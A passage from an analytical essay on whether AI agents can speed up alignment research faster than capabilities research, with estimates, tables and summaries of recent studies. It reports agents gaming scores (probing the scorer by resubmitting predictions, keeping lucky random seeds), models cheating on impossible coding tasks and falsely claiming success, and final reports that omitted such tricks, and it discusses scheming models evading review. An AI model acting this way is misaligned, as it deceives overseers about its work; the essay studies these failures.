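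Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for five days. Each had its own workspace, and they could post findings to a shared forum, exchange code, and send predictions to a server for scoring. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. In the invented example, the humans' student would be right 64.6 percent of the time and the agents' student 79.4 percent.

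The methods were mostly simple. One method used the student's existing sense of which training examples were similar, and kept the half whose labels best fitted that pattern. That alone gave a PGR of 0.75. Many of the directions that worked were ones Wen and colleagues had expected to fail.

The agents did much better when each started from a different vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some examples more weight. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they then reached a little under three times the human score. In the idea-production function, different starting points raise λ by reducing duplicated work. The agents did worse when told to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer try a quick test before committing to a long one.

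Wen and colleagues then tried the two best methods on tasks the agents had not worked on. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, and the coding score was still twice the human baseline. The runner-up reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. They also tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect their way of getting judgments out of the model was too crude, but they also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents work with.

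The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer.
- In coding, where the task was to judge whether a program worked, agents ran the programs and read off the result.
- Some changed a single prediction, resubmitted the whole set, and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose.
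- One trained many models that differed only in their random starting conditions, kept the luckiest, and used it to train the next round.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught. Limiting how often agents could submit predictions helped only when the limit was very strict.

The experiment shows that agents can supply a lot of cheap research labour on a problem with a clear score, but it doesn't establish a value of m. The humans did about 14 person-days of work, while the agents did 800 hours, or 100 eight-hour days. The humans also only tuned existing methods, and nobody knows how long they would have needed to reach 0.97. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that people also chose the problem and built the scoring system.

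Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. That would work only if the research needed few sequential steps. Each training run in their experiment took less than two hours, so five days allowed at least 60 consecutive runs, while a few hours would allow far fewer.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 human researchers

A second Anthropic study, in August, used problems closer to the everyday work of making a model safe. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that existing benchmarks measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks).

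For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and waited for a second AI system to check that the method broke no rules. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, looked at the scores, and tried again, for up to 48 hours in total. The agents could not copy good behaviour from a stronger model. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

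On the three to five benchmarks the agents could see for each failure, their methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. Those scores could have risen because the methods suited those particular benchmarks, so Chen and colleagues kept another benchmark hidden from the agents for each failure. The top method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The retrained models also behaved better than the originals in most conversations with an AI auditor that invented new scenarios.

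For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. Each had published on the failure they addressed and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

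Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average over several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20 percent. But the agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human idea. Research often needs just one good method, so comparing the best methods is probably more relevant than comparing the averages.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a fair comparison, because the humans submitted a plan and never saw a result, while the agents could learn that an idea had failed and fix it within the hour. A person with the same opportunity might have fixed whatever made an idea fail the check on general abilities.

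The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and every score contains some luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 2 points, the top one would look about 5 points better than it was. The hidden benchmark guards against this for testing whether a method works at all, but the comparison with the humans used the benchmarks the agents had been trying to improve their scores on.

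The check on general abilities was also loose. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the longer account on Anthropic's blog, reports that scores for following instructions fell for all ten chosen methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The tests were too small to reject a method for a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Some of the safety gains may therefore have come with a decline in instruction-following that a company selling the model would notice.

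The agents cheated less than one might expect from the April study. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly for resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance, and none of the flagged methods became a reported result.

When Chen and colleagues gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from, those runs did no better than 30 without one. This weakens the view that agents need an expert to suggest an approach, at least when they have a literature to read and a score to improve. However, people had still chosen which failures to work on and how to measure them.

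Another test was closer to the situation in the argument about m, where today's models help align tomorrow's. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the somewhat stronger Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. It could write training data but not change the training method, and it used about 2,400 training examples. After more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on that same kind of audit, which covered only the ten failures, so the result doesn't show that the two versions were almost equally safe in general.

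Chen and colleagues put an agent's model fees at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the researchers. Even if all five agents worked for the full 6.4 hours, overtaking the best human idea cost about $130 in fees. At that price, apart from the cost of chips, money would hardly limit this type of research.

Time could still limit the research. In 48 hours, an agent can do at most 96 half-hour training runs in sequence. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. If each test took two days, the same agent would get one result instead of 96. Estimates of m from small models and quick benchmarks may therefore be much too high for the research that matters most near the deadline.

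### Leike's case for building only the researcher

The hope that AI will do most alignment research predates these agents. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's plan to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research at roughly human level, use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem, and finish within four years.

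Leike later moved to Anthropic and co-wrote the April study. His January 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved*, gives the current version of his argument. Aligning a superintelligence directly might be extremely difficult, because people would not understand what it was doing. But they only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They can check its work because alignment research is their own field. If people could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, a model with human-level ability could too.

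AI-assisted alignment research would shorten the part of the research chain that people have to complete. Suppose alignment needs 30 years of dependent steps at human speed, and a trustworthy automated researcher could exist after the first three. If it does the remaining 27 years of work ten times as fast as people would, the whole chain takes 5.7 years. This speedup has to come from completing each step faster, not from running more copies of the researcher. The first three years of work would still proceed at human speed, so losing a month from them could still delay the handover to the automated researcher.

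Leike thought in January that such a researcher was close. Claude was already writing almost all of the research code for Anthropic's alignment team, running standard experiments and reading most of the transcripts in which researchers look for misbehaviour. It had also passed the team's brainstorming interview for job applicants. Leike expected the remaining steps to be small improvements to existing models, so safeguards could improve along with them.

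Leike also had evidence that developers could make models more trustworthy. Early in 2025, several new models deceived people or gamed tests, which worried him enough to write an internal memo. By the autumn, Anthropic's newer models did much better in automated audits, and fairly simple training data had reduced one serious kind of misbehaviour to almost nothing. However, people could still read and understand what those models produced, and Leike expects many current methods to work less well once they can't.

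Models may not be good at alignment research, because much of it has no clear score. Leike's team made little progress on such tasks in 2025, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that people may overlook the resulting errors. Leike answers that researchers have already found ways to measure progress in several areas, including weak-to-strong supervision. Where they haven't, models could try many ideas and repeat the most interesting results.

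He also argues that AI would help a great deal even if people had to keep making the decisions that require good judgment, because these take very little of a researcher's time. If they take 5 percent of it and AI does everything else almost instantly, m could approach 20, but if they take 20 percent, m could not exceed 5. Reaching either figure would also require experiments to finish almost instantly, which is unlikely for long training runs.

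### What the managers' poll implies

A footnote to Leike's essay gives one of the few estimates of m specific to alignment work. Around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, someone informally asked managers of alignment teams how many people they would give up to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. They answered 10 to 25 percent of their staff.

A manager who would give up a quarter of a team of 20, but no more, thinks that 15 people with AI do as much as 20 without it. If output is proportional to staff, AI multiplies it by 20/15, or 1.33. The answer of 10 percent implies 1.11. With diminishing returns to staff, the same answers imply a smaller m. For a share f of the staff and the λ of the idea-production function:

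m = (1 − f)^(−λ)

| Staff the manager would give up | m if λ is 1 | m if λ is 0.5 | m if λ is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 1.15 | 1.09 |

These values are far below the 10 or 100 at which losing early months would matter very little. The poll may understate the benefit, since managers might want to keep colleagues for reasons other than this month's output, such as expecting to need them later. It also covered only one moment, and according to Leike the tools had been taking over more of the work throughout the year.

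### Newer estimates of the multiplier

More recent estimates are higher, though most cover technical work in general. METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April. Their median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across three differently worded questions. They reported a larger gain in speed, about 3 times, probably because AI also speeds up tasks they would otherwise have thought not worth doing. METR's own staff, who work on AI safety, reported the smallest gains of any group.

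METR suspects that its staff were more careful because they knew about its earlier experiment. In that trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Such trials have since become difficult to repeat. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that many developers no longer wanted to do half their tasks without AI, even for $50 an hour, and that 30 to 50 percent held back some tasks for that reason. The missing people and tasks are probably those that benefit most from AI, so the trials now tend to underestimate how much AI speeds up work.

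Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure in a March 2026 poll of 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, tried to estimate the gain from AI without relying on people's impressions (Kwa, 2026). Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI agents. If programming used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives a gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5, because AI may write longer code than necessary and people may ask for programs they hardly need.

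That is the gain in a researcher's contribution. The research rate rises by less because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate scales with labour to the power 0.55, so a researcher gain of 2.5 gives an m of about 1.7. Safety projects that need little computing power would gain more.

In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a safety researcher gives a similar range based on experience, guessing that 6 to 12 months of better tools might make the work 1.5 to 2 times as fast as it was a year before. The estimate had been higher when the project used toy models and a set of experiments took less than an hour. After the project moved to real models, the experiments took more than three hours, the results were harder to judge, and more of the work was thinking about what to try.

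None of these figures measures how much the extra work improves safety, and Gan observes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but Gan points out that this doesn't give regulators a number to use. In Gan's main scenario, which rests on forecasters' judgments, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would need at least 17 months to make its final model safe enough. If AI help doubled the productivity of that research, the company would need about eight and a half months.

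Running more agents could make m much larger, but the labour needed grows faster than m. Multiplying the research rate by 10 takes 100 times the labour if λ is 0.5, and more than 2,000 times if λ is 0.3. Suppose the field has 760 researchers who each work 160 hours a month, and an agent does as much in an hour as a person. Reaching 100 times the labour would then take about 12 million agent-hours a month. At the April study's $22 an hour, that would cost about $265 million a month, more than twice what philanthropists gave to AI safety in all of 2024. AI companies could afford this, and agents that think faster than people would need fewer hours, but independent researchers might see a much smaller m than the companies do.

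How much research a month lost today would have produced also depends on how much AI already helps. If AI now doubles the rate of safety research and will later multiply it by 10, a month today is worth a fifth of a late month, rather than the tenth it would be worth if AI gave no help now. METR's respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. If the gains in safety research were the same, a month in early 2025 would have produced about half as much research as one in early 2027. That difference is much smaller than the tenfold one Christiano guessed at, though the respondents made their forecast months before 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

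## Why AI assistance may make early months more costly

A month lost now could slow down safety research even after AI accelerates it. Some of the work may stay at human speed, and automated research may depend on tests and reviewers that people have to prepare beforehand. AI may also speed up capabilities research, which would shorten the fast stage of safety research. The argument that early months matter less assumes that AI will multiply the rate of safety research whether or not people have prepared for it, and that the fast stage will last long enough to be useful.

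### Work that stays at human speed

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a whole task goes when only part of it speeds up. If people do a share h of the work at their usual speed, and AI does the rest k times as fast, the overall speedup is:

m = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

When h is 20 percent and k is 10, this gives an m of 3.6, as in the 100-day project. However fast the AI becomes, m can't exceed 1/h.

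| Share of work left to people | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Starting from the top left, halving the human share helps more than making the AI another ten times faster. People can do some of their share in advance, for example by agreeing on what would count as good evidence that a model is honest, so they don't have to argue about it every time an agent reports a result. If they did ten of their 20 days of work on the 100-day project before the AI arrived, the project would then take 18 days instead of 28. Losing the chance to do that work early adds ten days to the fast stage, when ten days of research are worth about 36 of today's.

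Agents may not have to wait for people at all. In the April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith suggests that agents could continue their research while people evaluate it, and people would step in only when they found a problem. This works well if errors are rare and reviewers find them quickly. If agents spend ten days building on a wrong result before anyone notices, they may have to redo those ten days of work.

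Amdahl's law also assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but in practice people change it. Anthropic's engineers could not have reached their eightfold code output otherwise. If coding used to take half their time, and each line still needed the same amount of other work, they could at most have doubled their output, because the other work would have filled the whole day. So they must be doing less of that other work per line, or AI must be doing some of it. Alignment researchers could also have agents run a thousand rough experiments instead of thinking hard about which ten to run, though someone would still have to decide which results to believe.

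### Errors that reviewers miss

Leike's plan relies on people being able to check an automated researcher's work. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that these checks may fail. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people align the next. Before deploying a new generation, developers need a good estimate of how likely it is to be scheming, meaning secretly and strategically pursuing a goal of its own. Even if the current agents aren't scheming, developers could become confident that a dangerous system is safe.

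Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, are crisp, meaning that experts agree on what counts as success. In a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. Few people could define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but anyone can see whether it does. The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgment is systematically wrong. For example, physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

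Alignment researchers face a task of this kind whenever they interpret their results. They can't put a very capable AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they study proxies, such as tests of honesty, signals from inside the network, or weaker models trained to misbehave. They then have to judge what the results imply about the system they are worried about.

They also have to combine results that may share a weakness. Suppose researchers start with even odds that a model is scheming, and each of ten papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong and the papers therefore provide no evidence either way. The probability of scheming is then about 5 percent, roughly fifty times as high,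 even if every experiment was done well.

Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to find agents' errors harder to catch than people's. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, which removes only the mistakes reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save an experiment under the name "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model being studied that it is taking a test. Agents with the same training are likely to share blind spots, so a second agent's approval adds less than a second person's would. Agents can also produce so much research that people check it in a hurry. Later, their arguments may use concepts that no human can understand.

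In most sciences, researchers eventually discover such errors when later experiments fail. Alignment researchers might discover one only after developers have deployed a misaligned system, when it could be too late to correct it.

There is good evidence that models pass off bad work as good. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29 percent of the time. They acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. Their claim that reviewers will miss more errors in agents' alignment research than in people's rests only on argument so far, and they propose experiments that could test it.

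Human review is unreliable even without AI. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second run. This disagreement is partly random, so adding reviewers reduces it, but more reviewers don't help if they all make the same mistake.

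### Reasons to expect better checking

Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks people can evaluate most alignment research in familiar ways. He distinguishes three kinds of research by how people judge it. They judge "number-go-up" work by whether a score has improved, and "normal science", which for him includes mathematics, by whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. They judge "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, mostly by thinking about it, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement.

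Carlsmith counts much of alignment research as normal science. If AI can do this work safely, it can help with the rest, because agents could run a huge number of experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work. He also expects companies to put a lot of effort into the problem, since they want AI to do valuable work in many fields where quality is hard to judge. But mistakes may do less harm in those fields than in alignment, and the solutions may arrive only after AI has begun to accelerate capabilities research.

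Another hope is that training models on a wider and wider range of checkable tasks will make them good at fuzzy ones too. Models have become good at writing, for instance, which has no exact measure of success. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people judge writing fairly well, so developers could train models on their opinions. That approach doesn't work for tasks where people's opinions are systematically wrong.

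AI could also help people judge claims, an approach known as scalable oversight. In one proposal, two AI systems debate a claim until they reach a single step on which they disagree, and a person has to judge only that step. Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share weaknesses. Carlsmith finds it hard to imagine such methods enabling ordinary online gig workers to evaluate new research in string theory.

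*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' judgment on research that has no automatic score. The agents received the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so they couldn't look up the answers. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credit for chips.

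The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas close to the authors' own, but dropped them after testing them on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

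AI reviewers had pointed out many of the problems that Kirgis and colleagues later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. When Kirgis's team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach, and developers have released stronger models since. Still, the result fits the concern behind Amdahl's law, because the agents could do the engineering but not the part that required judgment. The result is also mildly reassuring about hidden errors, since the graders easily recognized the papers as bad. But the graders had worked on the exact question for months, and few people reviewing thousands of automated experiments will have that experience.

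### What people have to prepare in advance

The automated alignment studies so far have relied on measures that people had already created, such as the score in the weak-to-strong study, which came from a 2023 paper. This is good evidence that preparation has helped. The claims that people will still need to prepare for the next stage, and that a month less of preparation will slow it down, are inferences.

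If the inference is right, losing an early month could reduce total progress by much more than that month's output. In the 144-unit example, researchers make 1 unit of progress a month for 24 months and then, with AI, 10 units a month for 12 months. If the stronger models arrive a month early and everything is ready for them, the total falls by 1 unit. But suppose agents can't work at full speed without new tests, which take people the whole 24 months to build. If the models arrive after 23 months, the agents have to wait a month for the tests, leaving only 11 fast months and a total of 24 + 110 = 134 units.

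Researchers might instead put the agents to work immediately with unfinished tests. If worse tests reduced the rate from 10 units a month to 9 for the whole fast stage, the total would be 23 + 108 = 131 units.

| State of preparation when the models arrive | Total research | Loss from one early month |
|---|---|---|
| Tests are ready | 143 units | 1 unit |
| Agents wait a month for the tests | 134 units | 10 units |
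| Agents start with worse tests | 131 units | 13 units |

Losing a late month would mean 10 fewer units, so an early month can be worth as much as a late one or more. This depends on whether preparation holds the agents up. If people would have finished the tests by month 20, losing an early month again means only 1 fewer unit.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest several preparations that could start now. To test whether a method of checking works, researchers need hard problems with known answers. They could use tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and measure how much AI help improves the non-experts' verdicts. One team could hide errors in a collection of papers for another team to find. Researchers could also give agents the notes, code and drafts from a finished project, to see whether the agents can continue it as well as people did. That requires somebody to keep good records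 during the original project.

People also have to supply examples and feedback. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work for AI to learn from and few experts who can judge new work.

Some tests are possible only for a limited time. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent something as good as a recent training method they had never seen. Before Epoch AI finished writing up the results, developers had released newer models that had probably learned the method from the published paper. METR's trials of AI coding tools had a similar problem once programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. If researchers lose a month of preparation before such a change, they may not be able to make it up later.

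But the fact that tests become outdated quickly is also a reason to build them late. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A benchmark built today may be too easy for the models of the fast stage. Experience in designing tests and judging research should stay useful longer, much like the skills that Ord thought people should acquire early.

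Agents may also do much of the preparation, since they can already build test environments. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if agents invent the measures too, any flaw that reviewers miss will affect every later project that tries to improve the score. If so, people should at least design the first measures. Checking measures that agents propose could take as long as designing them.

### When capabilities research speeds up too

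Even well-prepared researchers would gain little if the fast stage ended quickly. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do alignment research as well as the best human experts. So someone would probably have an AI with that level of research ability for at least a while before a catastrophe. The length of that period depends on how much AI speeds up capabilities research.

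Suppose the fast stage covers a stretch of AI development that would take 12 months at the old pace. If AI makes capabilities research c times as fast, the stage lasts 12/c months. Safety researchers make m units of progress in each of them, so:

research in the fast stage = 12 × m/c

The amount of safety research people can do for each step in AI capabilities therefore depends on the ratio m/c. The last column of the table below includes the 24 units from the earlier months.

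| Safety speedup (m) | Capabilities speedup (c) | Length of fast stage | Research in fast stage | Share of all research lost with one early month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 12 months | 120 units | 0.7% |
| 10 | 2 | 6 months | 60 units | 1.2% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.2 months | 12 units | 2.8% |
| 3.6 | 10 | 1.2 months | 4.3 units | 3.5% |

If safety and capabilities research both go ten times as fast, researchers do 12 units of safety work in the fast stage, as many as they would without AI. In the last row, a fifth of safety research stays at human speed while all capabilities research speeds up. Researchers then do less safety work than they would if neither field used AI.

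The 1 unit in an early month becomes a larger share of the total because the fast stage adds less. Late months become far more valuable still, since losing one of the fast stage's 1.2 months would remove 10 of the last 12 units. Slowing capabilities research during that stage would lower c and make the stage longer.

A ratio of 1 may also overstate the progress of safety research, because some steps take the same time however much AI helps. If a training run takes a month, researchers can do 12 in a row if the fast stage lasts 12 months, but only one if it lasts 1.2 months. Passing a new law or training a new specialist may take longer than the whole stage.

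Carlsmith describes the two speedups as competing feedback loops. Better AI helps people build still better AI, and it can also help them make AI safe. He thinks the most frightening scenarios are those in which capabilities research speeds up enormously while safety still depends on slow and scarce humans.

### Which research is easier to check

AI agents have done best on tasks with a clear score, and capabilities research seems to have more of these than alignment research. Capabilities researchers usually want a model to do better at something they can measure, so they can train it, test it and try again. Alignment researchers ultimately want to know whether a model will do something harmful after its release, and they can't safely find out by releasing it.

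| Field | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | Whether a small model trains faster; whether a model solves more coding problems | Which new ideas deserve an expensive experiment; when to abandon an approach |
| Alignment research | Whether a student model does better than its weak teacher; whether a model flatters users less on a benchmark | Whether an honesty test measures honesty; whether a result from a weak model applies to a stronger one |

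Kirgis and colleagues list twelve benchmarks and experiments in which AI systems do research that is scored automatically. Only one, the weak-to-strong study, was an alignment project. Some of this imbalance could be because far more people work on capabilities than on alignment.

A clear score isn't always enough. In the Epoch AI test that Owen and Bye describe, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access. The human method to beat was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

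Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower and seemed to be copied from older techniques. When Epoch AI compared the methods at similar training times and excluded gains that fell outside the rules, that figure fell to 15 percent.

Both models had also repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Their records show that they knew this inflated the results, and Fable 5 noted that some of the repeats had no other purpose. Its final report referred to the practice only briefly, while Sol's did not mention it at all. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably knew the published method already but still did not fully match it.

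The agents in the weak-to-strong study only had to beat a week of human tuning, while Epoch AI's agents were competing with a new method good enough to be the basis of a paper. Some of the alignment agents' apparent advantage may therefore come from an easier comparison. Epoch AI's test also suggests that AI is not yet good at every checkable part of capabilities research, which would limit c as well as m.

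### How fast capabilities research is moving

AI can speed up capabilities research without inventing important methods on its own. In the autumn of 2026, METR tried to measure the pace of progress at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the study's design. A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

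They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

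Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less specialized for benchmarks than its competitors' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complicated work.

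METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Whatever the cause, faster AI development leaves less time before the deadline. If development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long for each step.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid speeding up other AI developers. Readers have to trust METR's judgment, especially on how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

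### Whether safety research is keeping up

Cotra explains that if AI doubles the overall rate of AI progress, it must be helping individual researchers by much more than a factor of two. AI improves partly because developers use more computing power and partly because researchers find better algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and computing power's contribution stayed the same, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because (3 + 1)/2 = 2. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and AI adds only labour, tripling that rate takes nine times the labour.

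Cotra allows that algorithms may be improving only twice as fast, which gives a range of 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, so the gain may now have to be about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 from the company's internal models, but such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticized the company's use of a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

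Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code output was lower, at about 2.5, but covered only help with programming. With the exponent of 0.55 used there, doubling the rate of research would require a researcher gain of about 3.5. Kwa's allowance for longer code is also uncertain. In METR's first trial, a small group of programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code when they could use AI.

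The same tools could help safety researchers, and at first they might speed up safety research more than capabilities. Suppose AI makes safety researchers ten times as fast too, and the rate of safety research rises with the square root of labour because experiments need chips. Safety research then speeds up by a factor m of about 3.2. If capabilities advance at twice the old pace, m/c is 1.6, so each step in AI development would come with 1.6 times as much safety research as before. Safety research speeds up more because part of capabilities progress comes from computing power, which AI hasn't accelerated.

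If a fifth of safety research stays at human speed, then by Amdahl's law safety researchers become only 3.6 times as fast. This lowers m to about 1.9 and m/c to slightly below 1, which would remove the whole advantage. Projects that need few chips would do better, because their output depends more on labour.

Nobody has published a measurement of the ratio. The clearest hint is the small gain that METR's own staff reported in its survey, though the small figure may only reflect their caution. METR's assessment might have helped, because it was going to include a check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic ended that check before METR had reached any conclusion.

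The ratio could also change quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no visible bottleneck would stop the acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. AI can't yet make very important contributions to model training entirely on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might soon. If it learns to do that before it can reliably judge alignment research, c will rise faster than m.

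People may therefore have to finish preparing earlier than they planned. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. People who wait for a clear signal before building tests and training reviewers may find that the fast stage began months earlier.

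## Trading research time now for research time later

Researchers may recover some of the time they lose when AI advances early. If the advance uses up discoveries that developers would otherwise have made later, progress may slow afterwards, and the deadline will move by less than the initial jump. Payback is the share of the jump that researchers recover this way. If they recover that time close to the deadline, when safety research is most productive, an acceleration could even let them do more safety research in total.

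### How an early advance can slow later progress

Christiano made this argument in 2023, in comments on Conjecture's criticism of his defence of RLHF. He pointed out that AI progress also depends on companies gradually raising their investment, chips improving, newcomers learning the field and developers building products, all of which take time. An impressive model that arrives a year early speeds these up, but by less than a year. For example, a lab that finds a better training method a year early may still have to wait for a data centre to be finished on its original schedule.

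He thought it very plausible that making AI look a year better today would bring powerful AI forward by only half a year. Safety researchers would lose one year now and get back half a year later. They would break even if a year of research later is worth twice as much as a year now.

The same calculation works for other numbers. If AI jumps ahead by d months and the payback is p, researchers lose d early months and gain p × d late ones:

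change in research = p × d × r(late) − d × r(early)

They break even when:

r(late) / r(early) = 1/p

If 25 percent of the research time lost early is regained later, late months have to be four times as productive as early ones to make up for the loss. If they are ten times as productive, as Christiano's guess about most safety work implies, regaining 10 percent is enough.

In the 60-unit example, a new training method put AI two months ahead during the first 24 months. With half payback, the deadline moves by one month instead of two, from month 36 to month 35. In the capability case, the research rate triples when the stronger models arrive in month 22. Researchers then have 13 months at the higher rate, for a total of 22 + 39 = 61 units, a gain of 1. In the calendar case, the rate still triples in month 24, so the total is 24 + 33 = 57 units, a loss of 3.

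| Payback | New deadline | Change in the capability case | Change in the calendar case |
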